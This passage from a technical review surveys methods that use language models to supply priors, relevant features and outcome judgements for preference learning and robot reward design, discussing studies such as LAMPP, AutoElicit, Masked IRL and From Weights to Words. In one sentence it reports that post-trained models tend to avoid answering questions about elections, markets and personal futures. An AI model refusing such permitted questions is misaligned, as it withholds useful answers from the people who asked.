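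$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+p(\text{good}\mid c)-p(\text{bad}\mid c),$$

which is the expected value of the answer if "good" counts as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "bad" as −1.

| Squares from water | Wording in the prompt | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | −1 |
| 1 | close to | −0.3 |
| 2 | neither close nor far from | 0.6 |
| 3 | far from | 0.95 |

Choi and colleagues trained the robot for 100,000 steps, with ten random starts for each version of the reward. The robot entered the water 8278 ± 1079 times with the original reward and 2917 ± 85 times with the added reward, about 65% fewer. It learned the best route in both cases, so the benefit was fewer accidents during training.

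Most of the knowledge behind this result came from the designers. They stated that the robot isn't waterproof and gave an example of a hazard that counts as bad. They also put the distance to the water, which the environment measured, into words. GPT-3 supplied the common sense that water can damage something that isn't waterproof and that being next to a hazard is mildly bad. But a designer could have written a penalty of −1 for water as quickly as the sentence about waterproofing. Choi and colleagues didn't test a handwritten penalty or a prompt without that sentence, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the result was due to GPT-3 rather than the designers. The method would save more work in a setting with too many hazards for anyone to list.

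The rewards also look odd. A value of 0.95 means that GPT-3 gave "good" a probability of at least 95%, but entering a blank square is neutral in the prompt's own example, and dry ground far from water is usually blank. A bonus at every step on dry ground may also encourage an agent to linger there instead of heading for the goal. This robot did not linger, and Choi and colleagues mention a remedy, potential-based shaping, which rewards an agent for changes in a score as it moves, so that walking in circles earns no net reward.

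A more general problem is that the added reward measures how confident the model is in a verdict but not how much is at stake. If GPT-3 were certain that scratching the robot's paint and destroying the robot are both bad, both would score −1, but a reward function needs to score them differently.

### Asking for the conclusion or for a prior

A designer can ask a language model whether a particular shopper avoids nuts. Alternatively, the designer can ask how often people who avoid nuts read labels, then use Bayes' rule to infer whether the shopper is one of them. *LAMPP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared these two approaches on photographs of rooms. The vision network that labelled the objects in each photograph almost always mistook shower curtains for window curtains.

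In the direct approach, the prompt listed the objects that the network had detected, and GPT-3 completed sentences saying which room it was and what each object really was. In the other approach, GPT-3 supplied only background knowledge. Li and colleagues prompted it with statements such as "a bathroom has a shower curtain" and compared the probabilities of "plausible" and "implausible" as the next token. They rescaled the results across objects to get $p(y\mid r)$, the probability of object $y$ in room $r$. Leaving out a further step for objects that look alike, the label $y_i$ of an image region $x_i$ then has probability

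$$p(y_i\mid x)\propto\sum_r p(r)\,p(y_i\mid r)\,p(x_i\mid y_i)\prod_{j\ne i}\sum_{y_j}p(y_j\mid r)\,p(x_j\mid y_j).$$

The terms $p(x_i\mid y_i)$ come from the vision network. A bathtub elsewhere in the photograph makes a bathroom more likely, and a bathroom makes a shower curtain more likely.

| Method | Segmentation score | Largest gain | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision network alone | 47.8 | | |
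| GPT-3 gives the conclusion | 37.5 | Shower curtain, +16.9 | Toilet, −37.2 |
| GPT-3 gives a prior | 48.3 | Shower curtain, +18.9 | Desk, −2.2 |

The score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, averaged over 37 kinds of object. Both approaches corrected the shower curtains, but the direct one also changed labels that had been right. It gave GPT-3 a list of labels without the network's confidence in each, so a toilet recognised with near certainty was listed like any other object. The explicit model kept that confidence. Its average gain was small, and the shower curtains account for all of it, since their gain of 18.9 adds about 0.5 to an average over 37 kinds. The main advantage of asking for a prior was that it did little damage to the other kinds of object.

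In a second experiment, a simulated robot searched a house for an object. Averaged across object types, the original robot succeeded 52.7% of the time, the direct approach 61.2%, and the explicit model 66.5%. In the explicit model, GPT-3's prior also helped the robot decide whether it had really found the object. When Li and colleagues removed the prior from that decision, the explicit model's success rate fell to 58.8%, below the direct approach. Gelpí and colleagues found the same pattern with the restaurants, where GPT-4o was much better at judging single steps than at naming the person's preference.

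Rescaled plausibility is still a poor substitute for frequency. A towel and a bidet are both plausible in a bathroom, but towels are far more common. In a third experiment, on the order of steps in instructional videos, Li and colleagues tried more than 20 prompts, but GPT-3 still tended to return the steps in the order the prompt listed them. They also had to decide how much weight to give its answers. For each pair of steps, they multiplied GPT-3's probability by ten and used the result as a count, which roughly treats its knowledge of what follows a step as worth ten observations. They could not tell from the probabilities whether ten was the right number.

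### Asking for a distribution

GPT-3 is now obsolete, and later studies have mostly asked language models directly for a distribution, including its width. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) did this for linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. One task was to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia using data from sensors in their homes.

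The procedure starts with a description of the task in two parts, one that gives the language model its role and one that asks the question. A language model rephrases each part ten times, which makes 100 combinations. For each combination $k$, the language model gives its best guess of the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of every weight $\theta$. The prior is a mixture of the 100 answers,

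$$p(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{100}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(\theta\mid\mu_k,\sigma_k^2),$$

where the $\pi_k$ are random shares that add up to one. Bayes' rule then updates this prior on real data.

If the components have equal weights, the variance of the mixture is the average of their variances $\sigma_k^2$ plus the variance of their means $\mu_k$. The prior therefore widens when rephrasing the question changes the answer, but not when the model makes the same mistake under every phrasing.

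The infection data were private, so the language models could not have seen them in training. With an elicited prior and about 15 labelled examples, the detector reached an accuracy that it reached 220 days later in the study without the prior. The priors also improved prediction on public medical datasets, though the size of the improvement varied by language model. On heart disease, GPT-3.5 mostly returned a standard bell curve around zero, which neither helped nor harmed the learner.

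Capstick and colleagues also checked whether a model uses the knowledge it states when it makes predictions itself. They told GPT-3.5 to behave like a linear model, gave it random inputs, and fitted weights to its predictions. These implied weights often clustered around zero and differed from the stated ones on all five medical datasets, so two reasonable ways of extracting a prior from the same model gave different results. When the prompt also contained data, GPT-3.5 reliably imitated a linear model on only two of the five datasets tested, and it updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires on only one of those two. This is another reason to leave the updating to a separate algorithm.

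Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, relied more on the prompt. They asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for priors on the causes of heart disease and the strength of concrete. Each model had to propose a narrower and a wider set of priors, justify every number, and weight the two sets by confidence. The models got the direction of every association right, but their priors were often too wide or too narrow. The prompt also told the models to simulate consulting the literature. They referred to well-known research such as the Framingham Heart Study without looking anything up, so such references aren't evidence that a model has checked its numbers.

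The language model's output also has to be a valid probability distribution. *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) ensures this by fixing the family of distributions in advance and asking the model only for the parameters. When the prompt stated that nothing was known about a coin's bias, Gemini 2.5 returned Beta(1, 1), which treats every bias as equally likely. When the prompt expressed "quite confident" belief that the coin was fair, it returned Beta(5, 5). That is a weak reading of "quite confident", since the 95% interval under Beta(5, 5) runs from a 21% to a 79% chance of heads.

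Huang's prompts included the beliefs, much as the gridworld prompt included the fact about waterproofing. In a test on the Old Faithful geyser, the prompt gave the two typical waiting times of 55 and 80 minutes. The experiments show that a language model can translate a stated belief into a distribution, which is useful when a designer already has an expert, but they provide little evidence of what the model knows.

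When several answers disagree, the designer must also decide how to combine them. Suppose one phrasing of the label question gives Beta(8, 2), with an average reading rate of 80%, and another gives Beta(2, 8), with an average of 20%. For agents that hold different information, Huang favours a geometric average of the densities, because the result is the same whether the agents combine their views before or after seeing new data. Here the geometric average is Beta(5, 5), which puts 47% of its probability on rates between 40% and 60%, compared with only 7% in each original answer. A mixture like the one in *AutoElicit* keeps that figure at 7% and leaves both high and low rates plausible. The mixture seems safer for a preference learner, because a model that answers two phrasings of one question so differently has no stable answer, and the learner should stay unsure.

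### Sampling answers and inventing data

Instead of asking the language model for a rate, a designer can ask it to describe one shopper who avoids nuts and is buying a bar, repeat the request a thousand times, and count how many of the shoppers read the label. The count depends on the temperature, which controls how random the output is. At temperature $T$, the model chooses each token with probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is the token's probability at temperature 1. If the model assigns 70% probability to "she read the label" and 30% to the alternative, about 70% of the sampled shoppers will read the label at temperature 1, about 84% at 0.5, and 100% at zero.

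More samples give a more precise estimate of what the model tends to write. Even a million imaginary shoppers, though, add no information about real supermarkets beyond what the model already had.

The invented cases can also go straight into the learner's data. Capstick and colleagues describe a method by Gouk and Gao in which a language model makes up feature values, labels them, and adds the results to the real examples. The designer has to decide how many to add. With ten real purchases and 100 invented ones, the real shopper supplies only 9% of the data about herself. The model may also reproduce records from a public dataset in its training text. The method would then appear to work well on that dataset but fail on a new one. In their comparison, Capstick and colleagues got better predictions by asking the model for distributions instead.

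### Iterated in-context learning

Psychologists have long used an indirect method to find people's priors. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted it to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. To find GPT-4's prior for how long men live, they gave it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, the next prompt asked the same question about a man whose age was drawn at random between 1 and 80. They ran 100 of these chains for 12 rounds each and collected the final answers.

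The method works because a round leaves the prior unchanged. Let $h$ be the lifespan and $d$ the age in the prompt. If $h$ follows the prior $p(h)$, the computer draws $d$ from $p(d\mid h)$, and the model draws its next answer $h'$ from the posterior $p(h'\mid d)$, then $h'$ has the distribution

$$\iint p(h'\mid d)\,p(d\mid h)\,p(h)\,dh\,dd=\int p(h'\mid d)\,p(d)\,dd=p(h').$$

Chains with other starting points also converge on this distribution. Every age in the prompts comes from the model's previous answer, so the chain receives no outside information, and the influence of the starting point fades until the answers reflect only the model's expectations.

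Zhu and Griffiths applied the method to six everyday quantities, including cake baking times and film grosses. The peaks of GPT-4's priors matched those of people's priors when compared by eye. GPT-4's prior was more accurate than people's for the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate. Zhu and Griffiths also recovered GPT-4's prior for how strongly causes produce effects, then used it to predict further judgments by GPT-4. For causes that produce an effect, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the judgments, compared with 0.85 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72.

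The key assumption, as Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge, is that the model's answers are random draws from a posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) contrasts this with models that answer deterministically. Suppose a model always gives its best guess, which is that a man younger than 78 will die at 78 and an older man will die at his present age. Every chain would end at 78, because once the answer is 78, every later age in the chain is at most 78 and the answer stays the same. A researcher would conclude that the model assigns all its probability to death at 78, even if its probabilities were widely spread.

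Coin flips give a subtler example, which matters for eliciting any rate such as $q$. GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more, and its prediction set the odds for the next ten flips. Over repeated rounds, these chains drifted towards all heads or all tails, as they do with people, and Zhu and Griffiths took this to be GPT-4's prior. But the chains would drift in the same way if a model just repeated the share of heads it had last seen. Seven heads in ten would become a 70% chance of heads, the next ten flips might give nine heads, and once all ten flips came up the same, every later flip would too. More than half of such chains would reach that point by the twelfth round. The drift alone is therefore not enough to distinguish an expectation of biased coins from simple copying. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* uses estimating proportions as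 its case study in distinguishing random from deterministic answers.

### Having the model write a program

In the procedures so far, the language model fills in numbers in a statistical model that someone else designed. It can also design the statistical model itself by writing a probabilistic program, which describes how the data arise, including the role of chance. Inference software can then use the program to work out the causes from the data.

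*LLM-BI* (Huang, 2025) gave Gemini 2.5 a description of two variables. Gemini returned a prior for each unknown and a formula for the data, and standard software did the inference. The software estimated a slope of 1.82 from 100 artificial data points, close to the true value of 1.8. The description had already stated that the relationship was linear and that the slope was probably around 1.5 or 2, so this too mainly tested whether the model could translate a description into a statistical model.

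The output also varied between runs. In a related experiment, Huang described a slope that was surely positive, probably around 1.5 or 2, and very unlikely to exceed 10. One run returned a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and another an exponential distribution with mean 2. The probability of a slope above 5 is 0.1% under the normal distribution and 8% under the exponential. This difference hardly matters with 100 data points, but it would affect a preference learner that has seen only three purchases.

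One response is to generate many programs and average over them. Huang describes a method of this kind by Domke, called Large Language Bayes. If $t$ is the description, $m$ a program, $x$ the data and $z$ the quantity of interest,

$$p(z\mid x,t)=\sum_m p(z\mid x,m)\,p(m\mid x,t),\qquad p(m\mid x,t)\propto p(x\mid m)\,p(m\mid t).$$

Programs that predict the data well get more weight. Averaging over the programs helps when they differ by accident, but it can't add something they all leave out. If every program models the shopper as knowing what is in the bar, none of them contains $q$.

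A program that infers what someone wants from their purchases must also contain a planner. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the purchases cannot rule out a program that reverses both the wants and the planner. Only $p(m\mid t)$, which measures how likely the language model is to write each program, favours the sensible one, so the language model in effect supplies the normative assumption.

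### What post-training changes

Choi et al. and Li et al. could read GPT-3's token probabilities directly. Many commercial services now show only the model's text, so a designer has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. With $n$ samples, the 95% margin of error for a probability $p$ is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about ten percentage points for 100 samples when $p$ is one half. Rare answers require more samples, and the designer needs about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer of probability 0.1% even once. Such answers may matter for preference learning, for example when the question is whether a shopper has a dangerous allergy.

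Post-training also changes what the probabilities mean. A base model's probability for "yes" estimates how often text like the prompt continues with "yes". Training on feedback raises the probability of answers that score well. In a common form of this training, a penalty keeps the model close to the base model $p_0$, and the ideal result is

$$p(y)\propto p_0(y)\,\exp\big(R(y)/\tau\big),$$

where $R(y)$ is the expected score of answer $y$ and a smaller $\tau$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose that "yes" is correct 70% of the time, that the base model's probabilities reflect this exactly, and that a correct answer scores 1. With $\tau=0.1$, the odds in favour of "yes" rise from 2.3 to about 127, which is a probability of 99%. The model has learned nothing new about shoppers, but a designer who compares its answer tokens now gets a far more confident number.

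Asking the same model for a percentage may still produce 70, because feedback can reward an accurate percentage as well as a correct yes or no. Post-trained models are also much better than base models at returning only two numbers in a fixed format. The base version of GPT-3 that Armstrong's commenter tried mostly produced creative continuations. It is therefore more natural to ask for a distribution when using a post-trained model and to compare token probabilities when using a base model.

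Models that write out their reasoning before they answer need further care. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the probability of the final token mostly reflects that conclusion. If $z$ is a piece of reasoning, the model's overall probability for answer $a$ is

$$p(a\mid c)=\sum_z p(z\mid c)\,p(a\mid z,c),$$

so the designer has to sample many pieces of reasoning, even when the token probabilities are visible. The extra computation may be worth it. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek supplied some of the better priors in *AutoElicit*, particularly on classification tasks.

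Post-training can also make a model reluctant to answer. Zhu and Griffiths report that language models tend to avoid predictions about elections, markets and people's personal futures. They got answers about some speculative events by asking in two stages. For example, their prompts gave a year for the arrival of human-level AI and asked when superhuman AI would follow, and the chains settled on a median of 2042. Questions about what people want often touch on religion, sex, money and health, so models may evade those too.

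It is unclear whether a base model or a post-trained one is the better source of facts for preference learning. These experiments differ in model, prompt and procedure, so they do not isolate the effect of post-training. A direct test would ask the base and post-trained versions of one model the same questions, such as how often people with allergies read labels, and compare the answers with what shoppers actually do.

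## Which features of a situation matter to the person

A robot that watches someone hand over a mug may record the position of every nearby object and the angle of every joint in its arm, though the person cares about only two or three of these features. When a robot records so many features, some irrelevant ones are likely to match the person's behaviour by chance.

Suppose a person makes five choices between two options, and the learner records 20 irrelevant features. In each pair, each feature belongs to one of the two options at random. Any given feature has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing always on the option she chooses or always on the one she rejects. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 72%. After 20 choices, that chance falls to about 1 in 26,000.

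More data helps only if the irrelevant features vary independently of the relevant ones. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons. They generated the comparisons from a known reward, so they could check the learned reward functions against it.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
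|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

Tien and colleagues trained a robot to reach, using a reward function learned from preferences, but it folded its arm and spun instead. The learned reward function took joint angles and velocities as inputs, although the true reward ignored them. The robot performed drastically better when they removed such inputs, and worse the more of them they left in. The reward function's accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor predictor of the robot's performance.

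The feeding robot failed for a different reason. In most of the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from the front, and the learned reward came to depend on the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. Positions behind the patient's head therefore scored higher than the mouth. Specifying which features matter would not have fixed this, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth does matter.

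### A red wrapper

A small example shows what such knowledge changes. A shopper chooses between two snack bars on four occasions. One bar always has nuts and a red wrapper, the other has no nuts and a blue wrapper, and she takes the blue one every time. The third feature is sweetness. The bar she takes is the sweeter one twice and the less sweet one twice. The learner gives each feature $j$ a weight $w_j$ and minimises

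$$\sum_t \log\big(1+e^{-w\cdot d_t}\big)+\tfrac12\sum_j \Lambda_j w_j^2,$$

where $d_t$ is the features of the bar she took minus those of the bar she left. The first sum is the Bradley-Terry model's surprise at her choices. The second keeps the weights small, and $\Lambda_j$ sets how strongly it holds each one near zero. Normally $\Lambda_j=1$.

A language model can supply the learner with the information that shoppers seldom care about wrappers. Given this, a hard mask fixes the wrapper's weight at zero, while a soft penalty raises $\Lambda_j$ for the wrapper, here to 10. The last column shows the predicted chance that the shopper chooses a nut-free bar in a red wrapper over a nut bar in a blue one.

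| Learner | Nuts | Red wrapper | Sweetness | Takes the nut-free bar in red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | −0.74 | −0.74 | 0 | 50% |
| Soft penalty | −1.00 | −0.10 | 0 | 71% |
| Hard mask | −1.04 | 0 | 0 | 74% |

Sweetness varied independently of the other features, so the learner could infer its weight from the purchases alone. The purchases did not distinguish the effect of nuts from that of wrappers, so the learner without a mask split the blame equally between them, while the learner with the mask assigned it to the nuts.

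### Choosing what a robot sees

*LMPriors* selected variables for prediction with a hard mask, which keeps or drops each variable entirely. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) applies a hard mask to the images from which a robot learns by imitation. The robot copies actions without inferring a reward, but irrelevant detail is a problem for it too. A user describes a task, such as fetching something to drink water out of. For each object type and colour in the simulator, GPT-4 outputs yes or no for whether it belongs in the description of the scene. Software then sets the pixels of relevant objects to one and all others to zero, and the robot learns from this masked image.

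With 10 to 50 demonstrations per task, robots that imitated from masked images succeeded more often than robots that imitated from full images. They did about as well as robots whose features 18 people had picked by hand, and GPT-4's lists saved most of the time that picking by hand took. A robot can't react to an object that the mask has erased. Peng and colleagues also tried giving the robot both the masked and the original image, so that it still had the erased information. Both versions handled new colours and distracting objects better than ordinary imitation did.

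An instruction often leaves out what matters to a particular person. Someone who says "throw away the can" may walk around a drill on the floor because she avoids electronics, but GPT-4, given only the instruction, masks the drill out of the scene. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) used the person's behaviour to detect such omissions. Their program searches for two demonstrations in which she moved differently although the masked scenes look identical, which means the mask has probably removed something she cares about. GPT-4 then receives descriptions of the two full scenes, proposes preferences that could explain the change, and gives each a probability. If no preference stands out, the robot asks her.

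With 20 demonstrations per task, this method usually beat the earlier one, but the advantage was statistically significant in only four of nine simulated tasks. In a study with 12 people, asking about personal preferences, such as a favourite food, produced a significant gain. A physical robot that was given demonstrations of avoiding a drill also avoided a laptop, which it could not have learned by fitting to images of drills alone. The method assumes that a change in behaviour reflects a preference, so it will search for a motive even when a person is only wandering absent-mindedly.

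### Reading a person's reasons

The simplest way to learn what mattered is to ask the person after each choice. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, showed participants pairs of clips of a robot moving among people and invited them to explain which clip they preferred. GPT-4 identified which of three features (speed, distance to the goal and distance to humans) each explanation mentioned, and for each one, whether the robot had behaved well and whether the value was high or low. If someone liked that the robot kept its distance from people, the software found the part of the preferred clip where that distance was greatest, and training raised the reward there.

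Twenty people gave 400 comparisons with optional reasons, and another 20 gave 400 without. The robot trained with reasons reached a reward just above 0.8, and the one trained without them reached about 0.6. In two simulated tasks, the method needed half as many comparisons, but that result provides little evidence about language models because a program supplied the reasons in a form that needed no interpretation. The program named forward speed in one task and distance to the target in the other, and both are close to what those tasks reward.

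GPT-4 identified the right feature 86% of the time when checked against a human reader, and 11.5% of the features it reported were ones the participant had not mentioned. Holk and colleagues found that most of the errors still fitted the robot's general goal, which the prompt also described. Filling gaps in what someone wrote with what people usually want can help preference learning, but it will also make unusual people look more typical than they are.

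### Masked IRL

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) brought relevance masks into inverse reinforcement learning. A robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The scene is represented by 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the table's height. Each demonstration $\tau$ comes with an instruction $\ell$, such as "Stay away from the laptop". One neural network learns a reward $r_\theta(s\mid\ell)$ for all instructions, so what it learns from one person's preferences can help with another's.

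GPT-4o receives the instruction and an explanation of the 19 numbers. It reasons about each number in turn and returns a mask $m$, with $m_j=1$ if number $j$ matters and $m_j=0$ if it does not. For the laptop instruction, a correct mask keeps the positions of the gripper and the laptop. The network then minimises

$$-\sum_{(\tau,\ell)}\log P(\tau\mid\ell,\theta)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{s\in\tau}\;\sum_{j:\,m_j=0}\Delta_j(s,\ell)\Big].$$

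The first term is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a Boltzmann-rational person. In the second, $\Delta_j(s,\ell)$ is the size of the change in reward when the program adds random noise only to number $j$ of state $s$. The sum covers only the numbers that the mask marks as irrelevant. If moving the table changes the reward for an instruction about the laptop, the second term penalizes the network. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to fitting the demonstrations.

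People often give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away" or "Table". In these cases, GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. It looks for the object that explains the difference between the paths and returns a complete instruction, such as "Stay away from the table". If several objects fit, it returns more than one instruction. The comparison assumes that someone with no preference would take the shortest path, so a detour caused by clumsiness would count as a preference.

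In simulation, Hwang and colleagues defined 242 preferences by making each of five features, such as distance from the laptop, desirable, undesirable or irrelevant. They trained on 40 of these, fine-tuned on 30 others, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They scored each learned reward by how often it ranked the better of two new paths higher. The main baseline used the same network and instructions without a mask. Masked IRL scored up to 15% higher, and the baseline needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it.

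The Masked IRL experiments with vague instructions covered six preferences (being close to or far from the table, the laptop or the human), with ten demonstrations of each. GPT-5 recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time, compared with about 42% for a single blind guess. Training then used the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, which somewhat favors the method. Masked IRL with clarified instructions scored 21.4% higher than the baseline with vague ones.

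| Instruction | Share of the numbers kept that matter | Share of the numbers that matter that the mask kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |

GPT-4o's errors were mostly in keeping too much, which is safer than leaving out something needed. Clarification removed many of the unnecessary numbers but did not reduce the omissions, and may have added a few.

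In the physical test, two experts guided the robot's arm by hand to give 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. When the robot chose among recorded paths, its regret was lower than the baseline's by 44.8% with GPT-4o's masks and by 59.4% with perfect masks. The experts were acting out preferences the researchers had assigned, so the test covers imperfect human movement better than it covers the variety of human preferences.

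### What a wrong mask costs

Suppose another shopper avoids red wrappers because a company she boycotts uses them. Offered the same four pairs of bars, she makes the same four purchases as the first shopper. The mask leads the learner to conclude that she dislikes nuts, and with more confidence than a learner without the mask would have.

Her later choices could correct the error. Suppose a new learner sees her choose only between nut-free bars with different wrappers, and she always takes the blue one. The table gives the learner's predicted chance that she picks blue again, with the same penalties as before.

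| Purchases seen | No mask | Soft penalty | Hard mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 56% | 50% |
| 20 | 89% | 66% | 50% |
| 100 | 97% | 84% | 50% |

With a hard mask, the prediction would still be 50% after a million purchases. The soft penalty slows the learning of an unusual preference but doesn't prevent it. In the first example, the soft penalty kept most of the mask's benefit, predicting 71% compared with the hard mask's 74%. Unless the designer is certain that a feature is irrelevant, being able to correct a mistake seems worth losing three percentage points.

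The robot experiments are consistent with this. Hwang and colleagues also trained networks with hard masks, which replace the numbers judged irrelevant with zeros. These networks beat the baseline when the masks were perfect. With GPT-4o's masks they did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the soft version stayed ahead of the baseline. Hwang and colleagues think this was probably because the hard masks deleted useful information. That is plausible, but they report mask accuracy only for instructions about a single object, and GPT-4o omitted nothing relevant when those instructions were clear.

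The form of a soft penalty affects how easily data can outweigh it. If the reward is linear, adding noise $\varepsilon$ to number $j$ changes the reward by $w_j\varepsilon$, so the penalty in Masked IRL is proportional to $|w_j|$. Such a penalty keeps a weight at exactly zero until the evidence passes a threshold. With a penalty of $10|w_j|$ on the wrapper, the weight would stay at zero for the boycotting shopper's first 20 purchases and begin to move at the 21st. If the program sums the demonstrations, the sum grows with each new one and eventually outweighs a fixed penalty, but if it averages both terms, as is common when training in batches, more data doesn't change the balance between them.

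*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) sets the strength of the penalty separately for each feature. Its method repeatedly asks GPT-5.2 whether the feature is relevant to the task. If the model is fully confident that the feature is irrelevant, the penalty constrains the feature's weight about as strongly as the data constrain a typical well-measured weight. Lower confidence weakens the penalty proportionally. This rule is sensible, but GPT-5.2 might well call the colour of a wrapper irrelevant every time, which would be wrong for the boycotting shopper.

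### Giving names to directions

These methods start from named features. Many preference models instead describe each option with an embedding, a list of thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from text. These numbers have no names, so researchers can't ask a language model which of them matter to a person. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) works around this by finding directions in the embedding space that correspond to reasons people might give.

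In one method, a language model reads pairs of options, such as two films, and writes reasons for choosing each. The model condenses these reasons into a short list of dimensions, such as emotional depth or humour. It then compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into scores. Finally, a linear regression finds the direction $v_k$ in the embedding space that best predicts the scores for dimension $k$. The learner represents each choice only by its position along ten such directions in the 4,096-dimensional space.

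The learner can also show people what it infers. After a choice, the screen displays up to three statements such as "You prioritize moral integrity", and the person either confirms or removes each one, or adjusts it on a five-level scale. Her responses produce a second estimate of her weights, $\bar\theta$, and the learner minimises its surprise at her choices plus

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2.$$

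The second term is a soft penalty that pulls the weights towards what she said, with a strength $\mu$ that the designer chooses.

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two pre-registered experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. Each person made 20 choices, and each condition had about 150 people. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on choices the learner had not seen. "Tuned" results use penalty strengths picked using other participants' data, and "live" results use the settings that ran during the experiment.

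| Comparison | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, tuned | Films, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten named directions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Adding confirm-or-remove feedback | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Adding five-level feedback | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

The gains in the first row are statistically reliable, but random directions are a weak baseline, because ten of them out of 4,096 capture on average only about 0.2% of the variation between options, while the named ones capture about 15%. A better comparison is principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the ten directions along which options vary most, without using any knowledge of people. The named directions did somewhat better than the principal components on dilemmas and about equally well on films, so it's unclear how much of the gain in accuracy comes from knowing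 what people care about. The names are also useful because a person can read and correct "You aren't into action intensity", which she could not do with a principal component.

A person's corrections do not always improve a description of their tastes. For films, confirm-or-remove feedback did not improve accuracy, but participants clearly preferred the summaries it produced. So people's approval of a description of their tastes is weak evidence that it predicts their choices.

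Restricting the learner to ten directions is also a hard mask. Each film's embedding is computed from text that lists its director and leading actors, but none of the ten dimensions concerns the people involved in a film. The embedding may well capture a simple preference, such as watching anything with a favourite actor, but the learner can pick it up only through other features that actor's films share.

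## What actions lead to, and whether the result is acceptable

To decide whether to put a woman's cast-iron pan in the dishwasher, a robot needs to know more than that she cares about the pan. It also has to predict what the dishwasher would do to the pan and judge how she would regard the result. Asking a language model "Is it good to put the pan in the dishwasher?" combines the prediction and the judgment, so a designer can't tell from a wrong answer which one the model got wrong.

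Dishwashing strips off the baked-on oil that protects cast iron, and the bare metal then rusts. Suppose this happens 90% of the time, and that the owner values a rusty pan at −8 and a clean, undamaged one at +1. The value of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$V(a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,g(s'),$$

where $p$ is the prediction and $g$ is how acceptable each result $s'$ would be to her.

| Robot | Chance of rust | Value of a rusty pan | Value of using the dishwasher |
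|---|---|---|---|
| Right about both | 90% | −8 | −7.1 |
| Wrong about dishwashers | 5% | −8 | +0.55 |
| Wrong about the owner | 90% | 0 | +0.1 |

Both mistaken robots load the pan. The one that is wrong about dishwashers needs a fact about metal, which its designer could find in a manual or by testing an old pan, while the one that is wrong about the owner needs to ask her.

*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila, 2024) reports answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot that seem to show both kinds of error. In one scenario, a man puts a sea bream in his freezer in Paris and goes away. A snowstorm cuts off the city's electricity for a week. When he comes home, he wants to cook the fish for his friends. Copilot warned him about the fish, but ChatGPT and Gemini did not, although both could explain that spoiled food is a health risk.

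In another scenario, the chatbots had all the facts. A wealthy family at a picnic is missing one of the four poles of its canopy and tells two servants to take turns holding up the corner. When asked how often the servants should swap, ChatGPT and Copilot proposed a schedule. Khamassi and colleagues object that the family is using people as poles. Gemini proposed a schedule on one attempt and objected on grounds of dignity on another. These examples come from a few prompts to old chatbots, so they illustrate the errors but don't show how common they are. The canopy error is also harder to establish than the fish error, because some servants might rather hold up a canopy than carry trays.

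Moral judgement often depends on ordinary facts. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which tests whether a model can predict common moral judgements about scenarios described in text. They argued that predicting these judgements requires connecting physical and social knowledge to values. Almost everyone agrees that a host shouldn't poison his guests, but a person has to know that fish spoils in a freezer left without power for a week to see that the host shouldn't serve the sea bream.

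### Predicting what will change

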